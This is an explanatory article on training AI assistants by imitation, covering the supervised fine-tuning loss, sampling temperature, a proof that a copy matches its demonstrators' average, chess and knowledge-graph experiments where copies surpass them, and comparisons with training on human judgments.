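# The limits of training AI assistants by imitation: the demonstrators' ceiling, the missing bad examples, and learned bluffing

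## How an assistant is trained to copy written answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which developers turn a language model into an assistant by having it reproduce example answers. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with an answer written by a person or another model, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. SFT is a form of behavior cloning, which means learning to act by copying recorded actions, as when a driving program learns to steer from logs of human drivers. The method is simple, developers still rely on it in 2026, and researchers have argued since at least 2020 about what it leaves out.

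### What a base model does with a question

SFT starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models, the largest of which was trained in this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text.

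Predicting text is different from answering questions. Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) describes how a base model given a question may produce an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important and came up in some context. All of these follow questions in real documents (an exam paper is mostly questions), so none is a bad prediction. A skilled user can still get answers by writing a text that an answer would naturally complete, but few people want to work that way.

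The distinction between base models and assistants is less clear than it was when Goldberg wrote. The K2 Team adds a late stage of text prediction, called "mid-training", on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. This material already includes instruction-following examples and recordings of AI agents at work, laid out in chat format. A model trained this way would probably answer a plain question more often than the base models of 2023 did.

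### From prompts to a trained model

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole procedure used by LLM-jp, an organization that builds Japanese and English models. The developers first collected prompts from nineteen sources, the smallest with 240 questions about the model's own identity and the largest with more than 300,000 prompts. They then needed an answer to each prompt. Software joined each prompt and its answer into a single text, with markers showing where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In the developers' example, the user asks for the capital of Japan, and the assistant's turn contains a line of reasoning, the answer, Tokyo, and a closing marker, which teaches the model to stop. When a user asks the finished model a question, the text ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing a document at this point,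 but an answer always comes next in documents with this format.

The training itself minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token the demonstrator actually wrote, given the prompt and the demonstrator's answer up to that point. This is the negative log-likelihood, which *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Korean and English, treats as the standard choice. The prompt shapes the probabilities but adds no terms of its own to the sum, since the aim is to teach the model to write answers and not to write questions. Some developers weight the terms. In *EviScene* (2026), on a system that checks the factuality of images, tokens of tool calls and of the final report count double,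 reasoning tokens count once, and instructions count zero.

This example uses the answer "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
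| of | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Japan | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Tokyo | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| (end of answer) | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 2.71 | | 1.04 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the first column gives the chance that the base model would produce exactly this answer, about 6.6 percent. After training, the chance is about 35 percent. Half of the original loss came from the last row, because the base model tended to continue past the answer, perhaps with another quiz question. Training mostly removed that tendency. The fact itself added almost nothing to the loss, because the model had already learned it in pre-training.

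The sum also weights all tokens equally. A probability of 0.50 on "The" adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.50 on "Tokyo" would have added the same amount, although only "Tokyo" affects whether the answer is true. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made this criticism early, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noting that training on likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from an unlucky choice among synonyms.

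The amount of material used for this training varies enormously. LLM-jp made two passes through a set of about 5.4 billion tokens. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for its largest model, still only about 2 percent of the amount used in that model's pre-training. The *EviScene* system learned a narrower task from 4,872 demonstrations.

### Choosing words from probabilities

A trained model yields probabilities, and some rule has to pick the actual words. The usual rule draws each token at random, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the odds. With temperature $T$, a token whose learned probability is $p_i$ comes up with probability

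$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "The" as its first word, 0.20 to "Tokyo" and 0.10 to "Japan's". At a temperature of 1, it picks words with those probabilities. At 0.5, the formula squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Near 0, the model opens with "The" almost every time. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely words more likely.

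Developers set the temperature according to what they want. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at 0 for their final human evaluations because they had found that it did better than higher settings. LLM-jp's developers wanted variety, so they had a model make 100 attempts at a new variant of each of 2,243 handwritten math problems, at a temperature of 0.9. In *AutoMaster* (2026), the model that supplies the demonstrations runs at 1.0, so the student copies outputs drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, which are not always the most likely outputs.

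### The alternative: the model writes and a judge scores

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers instead of copying written ones. Something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts in three steps: people compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model then wrote summaries and was trained on the reward model's scores. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, it can replace the reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes RL across many such tasks, with 16 attempts at each prompt. The feedback is less detailed than in SFT, because a demonstration supplies a target for every token, whereas a score usually covers a whole answer and, as Goldberg points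 out, does not show which part was good. Scoring is also expensive when people have to do it, but it gives the model feedback on the answers it actually produces.

Most pipelines combine SFT and RL, often with SFT first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows that order for its specialist models. The K2 Team reverses it for its largest model. It trains five experts with RL, merges them, and then uses a last round of SFT to fill the remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar software formats. LLM-jp uses no RL. It follows SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled).

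### Who writes the demonstrations

In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the demonstrators were Reddit users who had summarized their own posts. Today the demonstrator is mostly another model. LLM-jp had gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, write the reasoning and final answers for most of its prompts, including a Japanese set that already had human-written answers. The same model then graded the results on five scales, and LLM-jp kept only the answers with full marks on all five. A model that grades its own work will still tend to pass mistakes it cannot recognize.

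NVIDIA used more models. For chat, its developers generated several candidate answers with GLM-5 and used a reward model to choose the best. For competitive programming, they used gpt-oss-120b and discarded failed attempts. They put recordings of agents repairing software through a further check, removing those where the agent kept alternating between edits and tests without making progress, or edited code without ever running a test. A model trained on them would learn these habits along with the repair. The company Writer, in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), calls its corpus fully synthetic, though its in-house experts wrote some of the prompts.

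People still write some of the answers. LLM-jp kept the original answers in a set of safety-related prompts and had gpt-oss-120b add only the reasoning. Its volunteers also answered questions about the organization and its models. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the preferred answer in 4,899 of 5,386 preference pairs. These examples suggest that developers still use human writers when they want a particular stance, and models when they want many correct solutions.

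A model can also serve as its own demonstrator. In *ActICL* (2026), each model works with both images and text and trains on 4,000 of its own attempts that earned full marks. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) uses what it calls rejection-sampling SFT, which collects several attempts per question, discards those whose verdict disagrees with the recorded label, and trains on the remaining attempt with the best automatic score. The training data in Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) likewise includes recordings of agents whose steps the developers verified by running them.

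This filtering makes "copying" a less accurate description of SFT than it used to be. Goldberg counts any method that relies on an outside scoring function as RL, whatever its mechanics, and by that definition much of what developers now call SFT is RL. The training step is still imitation, but a judge has already selected the examples, so arguments against imitation apply fully only to unfiltered demonstrations.

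### Three limits, and where they were set out

A model trained to copy written answers tends toward the quality of whoever wrote them. Stiennon and colleagues noted in 2020 that a model trained to maximize likelihood has to put probability on all its demonstrations, including poor ones. The K2 Team makes the same point about data written by a teacher model, which is "at best as good as the teacher". The team tries to get around this limit by having the teacher answer a question from a few short passages, which it does reliably, and then training the student on the same answer paired with the full document, which can be up to 512,000 tokens long.

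Good examples alone do not show which other answers are bad. Goldberg took this argument from formal learning theory, where a learner that can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead than one that only sees examples.

Training a model to copy answers that rest on facts it lacks can teach it to make facts up. AI safety researchers were already discussing this problem in 2021 as a form of miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The problem reached a wider public in April 2023 through a lecture at Berkeley by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The university's event page, EECS's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advertised an account of the work behind ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his explanation of why such models invent things. Goldberg published his essay the same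 month. He credits Schulman with its central argument, which he regards as the one that makes something like RL necessary.

The essay begins with an argument that Goldberg himself did not find convincing. There are many good ways to say the same thing, but SFT rewards only the one the demonstrator wrote. In the worked example, when the probability of "The" rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the combined probability of all other openings falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and these include the correct one-word answer "Tokyo." The demonstrator's wording may also be hard for the model to learn, even when it could already produce an equally good answer. Goldberg grants that the argument is intuitive, but replies that supervised training works very well in practice and RL is difficult, so the problem can hardly be fundamental.

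He seems right about the first half. Over thousands of demonstrations, some writers will prefer the short answer and others the full sentence, so their effects partly cancel and the model learns a mixture of wordings, none of them wrong. The worry about unfamiliar wording has held up better. *ActICL* selects examples from each model's own attempts to keep them within what that model can already do. Neither half is a strong argument for RL in particular. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay asked whether tolerance for many wordings needed RL or only judgments about which answer is better. DPO, as LLM-jp uses it, needs only the judgments.

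## Why a copy matches the average demonstrator, and when it can do better

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a mathematical counterpart to the K2 Team's remark that data from a teacher model is at best as good as the teacher. They show that under idealized conditions, a model that copies several demonstrators at once scores exactly the demonstrators' average. They also show that the same model can beat every demonstrator at a lower temperature, provided the demonstrators make different mistakes.

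### The proof

Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators, and demonstrator $i$ responds to a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Here $y$ stands for a whole answer and not a single token. Each training example comes from one demonstrator, picked at random, so the answers in the training data follow the average of the $k$ distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

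The loss for one example, summed over its tokens, equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the whole answer. With unlimited data, training minimizes the expected value of this loss. For a single prompt, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) = H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, p)$$

The term $H(\bar f)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, a measure of how much they vary, and training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution equals the demonstrators' average, $p = \bar f$.

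Now give every answer a score $r(x, y)$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score of a demonstrator is a sum of these scores weighted by probabilities, so averaging the distributions also averages the expected scores. Writing $R$ for the expected score over all test questions,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three demonstrators are right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, their copy is right 70 percent of the time, which is their average. Dropping the weakest demonstrator raises the copy to 80 percent, while adding a fourth who is right 60 percent of the time lowers it to 67.5. More demonstrations help here only if they come from better demonstrators.

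### Conditions behind the result

The proof depends on several conditions:

- All demonstrators face the same mix of questions, and each of them is equally likely to be the one who answers.
- Every test question has some chance of appearing in the training data.
- The model has unlimited data and can fit any distribution of answers.
- The model answers at a temperature of 1.

The condition about data and fit is unrealistic. A real model sees a limited number of examples and fits them imperfectly, which often makes it do worse than its demonstrators. But Zhang and colleagues show that the ceiling remains even without these problems, so a larger model or a longer training run would not remove it.

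The condition about who answers which questions is also unrealistic. Physicians write more about medicine than lawyers do, and a copy of both groups can benefit from that, even at a temperature of 1.

### A lower temperature works like a vote

Temperature is the easiest condition to change, since it requires no new training. Suppose that half of the demonstrators' answers to a question are right, and that the errors are spread evenly over five different wrong answers, with 10 percent each. For a different question, 40 percent of the answers are right and the other 60 percent all repeat the same misconception. The temperature formula gives these chances of a right answer:

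| Temperature | 50% right, five wrong answers at 10% each | 40% right, one wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a sampling temperature near zero, the model always gives its demonstrators' most common answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the right answer does not need a majority. It only needs to be more common than each of the wrong answers. If 40 percent of the answers are right and the other 60 percent are split evenly over six wrong answers, the model is right every time.

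A real test would contain both kinds of question. With the two in the table, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raises the overall score only if more than four in nine questions are of the kind with scattered errors. A lower temperature can also stop the copy from giving answers that only a minority of the demonstrators knew. If four demonstrators in ten always know the answer and the other six share a misconception, the copy is right 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but never right at a temperature near 0.

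The vote can even work with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues describe one who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. The best answer is still the most common one, so a copy at a low enough temperature gives it every time and outperforms the demonstrator. In pipelines like the one in *AutoMaster*, the teacher is a model running at a temperature of 1, so some of its mistakes will be unlucky draws, which a student at a lower temperature can avoid.

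In another of their cases, several demonstrators each know one area and guess everywhere else. For example, suppose there are ten demonstrators, ten equally common areas, and four options per question. In each area, one demonstrator knows the answer and nine guess, so the right option gets 32.5 percent of the answers and each wrong option gets 22.5 percent. At a temperature of 1, the copy is right 32.5 percent of the time, the same as each demonstrator. At a temperature near zero, it is right on every question, although each demonstrator knows only a tenth of the answers.

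All this assumes unlimited data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who makes an error with probability $\eta$ at each step of an $H$-step task. They find that the number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs to match an error-free version of that demonstrator grows, in the worst case, in proportion to $1/(1-\eta)^{H+2}$, even if the learner knows how often the errors occur. With an error rate of 1 percent, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps would almost never be free of errors. The vote may need little extra data for short answers, but for long chains of reasoning it could need more than anyone can collect.

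### Chess models that outplayed their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill and each move has a standard notation. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess site, played between January and October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third, so most players in each set were weaker than the cap. The models received the games as plain text, one character at a time, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

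The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. To rate Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5, they first had them play several hundred games on Lichess against bots with known ratings. The three levels rated about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

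At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

A rating of 1500 is about average on Lichess, where the mean is 1525, 5 percent of players are rated below 1000, and 10 percent are rated above 2000 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). The first model therefore learned from some of the site's weakest players but played about as well as an average one.

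The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played against Stockfish level 1 at the low temperature, and compared each of the model's moves with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the model's chance of winning at 37.8 percent on average for the alternatives and about 40 percent for the moves the model had played. The difference was small in most positions, but more than 5 percentage points in some. This fits the idea that a weak player makes reasonable moves until a serious blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

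Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that had occurred more than 100 times, the entropy of the moves people chose fell as the rating cap rose. They interpret this to mean that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. The stronger player's knowledge is entirely missing from the data, so a vote among the weaker players cannot supply it.

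The explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. Frequent positions occur mainly in openings, and high entropy can also mean that a position allows several good moves. All three models also ended up near 1500 or below, so that may simply be the limit for a model of this size playing without a board. Results in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) suggest otherwise. A model Badanin trained on games between players rated at least 1800 beat the 1500 model by 363 rating points over 200 games. It beat Chess-GPT, which has the same size and text format as the 1500 model, by only 166, so Chess-GPT seems to be stronger than the 1500 model. Neither size nor format therefore seems to impose a limit at 1500, although Badanin restricted all models to legal moves and Zhang and colleagues did not.

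### Mistakes that demonstrators share

Maia, an older project, shows a similar pattern. It is a set of nine chess models from 2020, each trained to predict the moves of players within a band of 100 rating points. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that every version plays above the level of its training data. It compares playing the lowest-rated version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) lists that version's rating in blitz, a fast form of the game, as 1487, nearly 400 points above its target.

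The highest version fits their claim less well. It learned from players rated in the 1900s, but a game page on Lichess lists it at 1686. A bot's rating depends on who plays it, and frequent opponents may learn its weaknesses, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, the difference between the lowest and highest versions resembles the one between the models with caps of 1000 and 1500.

Maia's results also suggest how many errors a vote would leave in place. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reports that even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 percent of the time. The group had thought weak players might mix good moves with random blunders, which would be impossible to predict. When Maia predicts a blunder correctly, that blunder is the model's most probable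 move, so lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to play it.

Badanin found something similar with written text. His chess model follows descriptions of a playing style, and he needed descriptions for some 30 million records, each covering one player's side of a game. Gemma-4-31B, Google's openly released model, wrote about 3 million sets of descriptions, and a much smaller model learned to copy them. A program checked whether the descriptions contradicted the game, for example by mentioning a sacrifice that never happened. The small model always chose its most probable words, and its claims matched Gemma's more closely than a second sample from Gemma did. But 4.5 percent of its descriptions contradicted the game, almost the same as Gemma's 4.7 percent.

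The low temperature had removed the teacher's random variation but kept its habitual mistakes. Badanin then retrained the small model on only the sets in which the program had found no contradiction, which were 80 percent of the total, and its error rate fell to 0.5 percent. This was far below the teacher's rate, but reaching it required a separate check of the training data.

### Three routes past the demonstrators

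Besides canceling errors, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways for a copy to surpass its demonstrators in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: drawing on whichever demonstrator knows the subject, and combining knowledge spread across several demonstrators. They tested all three on a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two entities, such as a film and its screenwriter. The graph's structure, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links, came from Wikidata, a public database, but the names were fictional, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand.

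Simulated demonstrators wrote short paragraphs about the entities. Each demonstrator had its own version of the graph, in which some links were correct and others led to a wrong entity of the same type, such as the wrong country. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete facts from the true graph.

In a test of whether errors cancel out, each demonstrator knew a random selection of facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual demonstrators, in line with the proof. A right answer that makes up only 20 percent of the responses can easily be the most common one when the wrong answers are scattered over many entities.

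A copy can outscore each of its demonstrators even without a low temperature, if they write mostly about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones, and a physician has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If both wrote equally often about both subjects, their copy would also score 60 percent. But if each writes 80 percent of the answers in their own field, the copy is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of the time.

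Abreu and colleagues derive a general condition for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their expected scores on question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ and $g(b \mid x)$ be the chances that an answer to that question in the training data comes from one or the other. At a temperature of 1, the copy beats $a$ only if $g(b \mid x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))$ is positive on average over the test questions, and it beats $b$ only if $g(a \mid x)\,(r_a(x) - r_b(x))$ is. Adding the two gives

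$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

In other words, demonstrators must tend to write more about the questions they are better at. If both write equally often about every question, the left side is zero and the ceiling applies again. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it also holds when one demonstrator is better at everything and writes more about everything, and the copy then still does worse than that demonstrator.

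The researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas and let each demonstrator know some areas better than others. A setting called $\alpha$ determined how closely the demonstrators kept to what they knew. At $\alpha = 1$, they never wrote about an area in which they knew nothing. At 0.8, they still wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up from such an area. The model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and, with enough demonstrators, became almost perfect, even when each of them knew only 1 percent of the graph.

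Abreu and colleagues present this as a solution for cases where people outside a field share the same misconceptions. But the demonstrators' errors again seem to have been random substitutions, so the experiment does not really test that claim. If a misconception is common enough, many people who hold it will write about it too.

Combining knowledge proved much harder. Each demonstrator in this experiment knew one area perfectly and wrote nothing false. Each test question required two facts from different areas. To name the award received by a certain film's screenwriter, for example, the model had to combine one demonstrator's knowledge of the screenwriter with another's knowledge of the award. The training data included 80,000 two-step facts, with both parts from the same area, to teach the format. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the entity that appears most often with the second relation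 (here, the most common award), reached 20 percent accuracy. The trained model, with about a billion parameters, reached 34 percent, or 37 percent when the paragraphs stated the single facts in more varied wording. It knew almost all the single facts but had difficulty combining them.

The score rose above 60 percent when the model could name the intermediate entity before the final answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this changes the task. Each step is now a fact that some demonstrator knew, and the model only has to recall two facts in a row.

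They also offer a theoretical reason why a model would combine facts. Storing every two-step example separately takes one entry per example, while storing the single facts and a rule for joining them takes one entry per fact plus a fixed number for the rule. A learner biased toward simpler solutions should therefore learn the rule once the number of examples exceeds the number of facts plus the entries for the rule. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, but the model still failed on most of the test questions. Either the rule takes many entries to store, or the bias toward simple solutions is weaker in real networks than the argument requires.

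### From chess moves to written answers

None of these routes gives a model knowledge that was absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Their chess models chose good moves more often than weak players did, but the weak players already made those moves some of the time. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Even the answers to their two-step questions followed directly from facts in the training data.

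Zhang and colleagues found some evidence in ordinary language. They tested several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the scores. However, this compares each model with itself at other temperatures, so it does not show that any model surpassed the people whose text it learned from.

Assistants' training data also differs from a set of chess games. Most prompts come with only one answer, so a vote is possible only if the model treats similar prompts as the same question. The same problem arises in the middle of a chess game, where most positions are unique, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models handled it by representing similar positions in similar ways. Many developers also rely on one main demonstrator, as LLM-jp did with gpt-oss-120b. A lower temperature can remove that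 model's random slips, but the data contains no other demonstrators to outvote its consistent mistakes.

A model chooses one token at a time, so a low temperature favors the most common opening, which may not lead to the most common answer. Suppose 60 percent of the demonstrators answer correctly, using four different first words with 15 percent each, and the other 40 percent give the same wrong answer in the same words. Near a temperature of zero, the model will start with the first word of the wrong answer and probably finish it, although most of the demonstrators were right. This is less of a problem for a chess move or the name of an entity, which can be written in few ways. For longer answers, researchers can sample many complete attempts and count how often each final result occurs, so that differences in wording don't split the vote.

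## Written answers against judged answers: what assistant training has shown

Developers of assistants used human judges because a vote cannot pick out the best summary of a text when no two people write the same one. Between 2020 and 2023, three projects at OpenAI and one at Meta trained models first on answers that people wrote and then on people's judgments of the models' own answers. Their results suggest that the demonstrators' ceiling matters in practice and that judges can raise it.

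### Comparisons with the original writers

Stiennon and colleagues trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then tested the models against those same summaries. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of between 24 and 48 tokens. Paid labelers preferred the summary by a supervised model, trained to imitate the originals, to the original 43 percent of the time. For a model a tenth of that size, trained by RL on labelers' judgments, the figure was 61 percent. The supervised model ran at a temperature of 0, which means it always chose the most likely next token, so it already had whatever advantage could come from pooling the choices of thousands of writers.

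Part of the improvement came from length, since the RL-trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. They also gave full marks for overall quality to 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 23 percent of the human-written ones and 20 percent of those from a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

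Reddit users' summaries are not a very demanding standard, though. People write them for free and probably quickly, while the judgments took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford a comparison with an equal amount of carefully written demonstrations, so they could not separate the effect of judging from the effect of paying people to be careful. Poor reference summaries are also easy to beat without RL. For a set of news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, and a model trained only to copy the reference summaries also beat them when sampled at a low temperature.

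Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made a fairer comparison, because they paid their demonstrators and held them to much the same criteria as the judges. The demonstrators used a text-only web browser to answer questions from Reddit, such as why people consider certain words bad. About 6,000 of these demonstrations taught GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to search, follow links, quote passages and write an answer with references. Labelers also compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, and a reward model learned from most of these comparisons to give each answer a score $r$, such that

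$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that a labeler will prefer A about 73 percent of the time.

The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time and to the plain copy's 68 percent of the time. If the formula holds across these comparisons, the two results imply that the plain copy would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37 percent of the time. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with the 43 percent for Reddit summaries in that both copies were somewhat worse than the people they copied.

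Nakano and colleagues concluded that human feedback was essential, but added that a less noisy copy might also have passed 50 percent. They had some reason for caution, because adjusting the copy's temperature and training length had already closed much of the gap they first saw between it and a model trained with RL. The copy also wrote one answer per question while the best system wrote 64, so some of the best system's advantage came from extra computation.

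### Judged models against copies

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the general requests that customers sent to OpenAI, producing a family of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of the models' answers for another 33,000, with four to nine answers per prompt. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a copy of the same size 73 percent of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

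This is the clearest result in favor of training on human judgments over imitation alone, but it is only indirect evidence about the demonstrators' ceiling, because the baseline was the imitation-trained model and not the contractors' own answers. The model trained on judgments also used more human work, since it learned from rankings in addition to all the demonstrations, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

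*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's openly released models, describes how the developers came to rely less on written answers. They set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources because fewer, better ones gave better results, and they stopped collecting their own at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples closely, they were surprised to find that the trained model's answers were often as good as the human writers'. They then moved more of their annotation work to comparing answers, and eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

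The developers concluded that the performance of a model trained to copy annotators is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". At a temperature of 1, the proof in the previous section puts the cap lower, at the average annotator. The developers also observed that the model learned from the worst annotators, and that training on judgments gradually removed the worst answers. They conjectured that RL from human feedback is the reason language models write better than people in some cases, but for the first four versions, what they called RL was only rejection-sampling SFT with a reward model as the judge.

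*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports an experiment in which people commented on 100 summaries written by a model. The model revised its summaries using such comments, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51 percent of the time, give or take 5 points. The figure was 44 percent when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the unrevised summaries instead.

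### Why judging can succeed where writing fails

A demonstrator has to produce a good answer, while a judge only has to recognize one. The *Llama 2* paper compares this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticize without being able to make it. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing an excellent answer each time it tries a question. In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one excellent answer is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96 percent. A judge who can pick it out gets an excellent answer to almost every question, even if the judge could not have written one.

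Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when judgments teach a model more than good examples do. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on datasets that paired a better answer with a worse one. Some models learned to imitate only the better answers, and others learned to score the better answer in each pair higher. They then measured how accurately each model ranked new answers.

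The models trained on comparisons did much better on tasks where quality was a matter of degree, such as summarizing, and their advantage often grew with size. The two methods performed about equally on tasks where an answer was either right or wrong, such as writing Python functions to pass tests. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to a choice that imitation forces on developers. They can train only on the very best answers, which leaves few examples, or include weaker ones, which the model then learns to imitate. This choice does not arise with right-or-wrong tasks, because all correct answers are equally good.

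The test favored the models trained on comparisons, since they were trained to rank, and it did not measure how well either group could write. The tie on code may also be partly an accident. Askell and colleagues note that experiments elsewhere on math problems gave a different result, and suggest that their own imitation models did well because they had already seen a lot of Python.

There is also a theoretical puzzle about why a separate judge should help at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons used to train it. Developers could train the language model on the same comparisons directly, as DPO does. Under ideal conditions, the two methods give the same result. RL with a bonus for varied answers leads to a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$,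 so for any two answers $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\log p(A \mid x) - \log p(B \mid x) = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

The difference in score becomes a difference in log-probability, so every reward model corresponds to a language model that fits the comparisons equally well. The best reward model corresponds to the best language model, so training a reward model first seems unnecessary.

Swamy and colleagues trained some summarization models directly on human comparisons and others with a judge, a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Both versions used the same starting model and optimization method. In the version with a judge, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. This version produced better summaries, as evaluated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also improved a model already trained directly on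 the comparisons, without any new human data.

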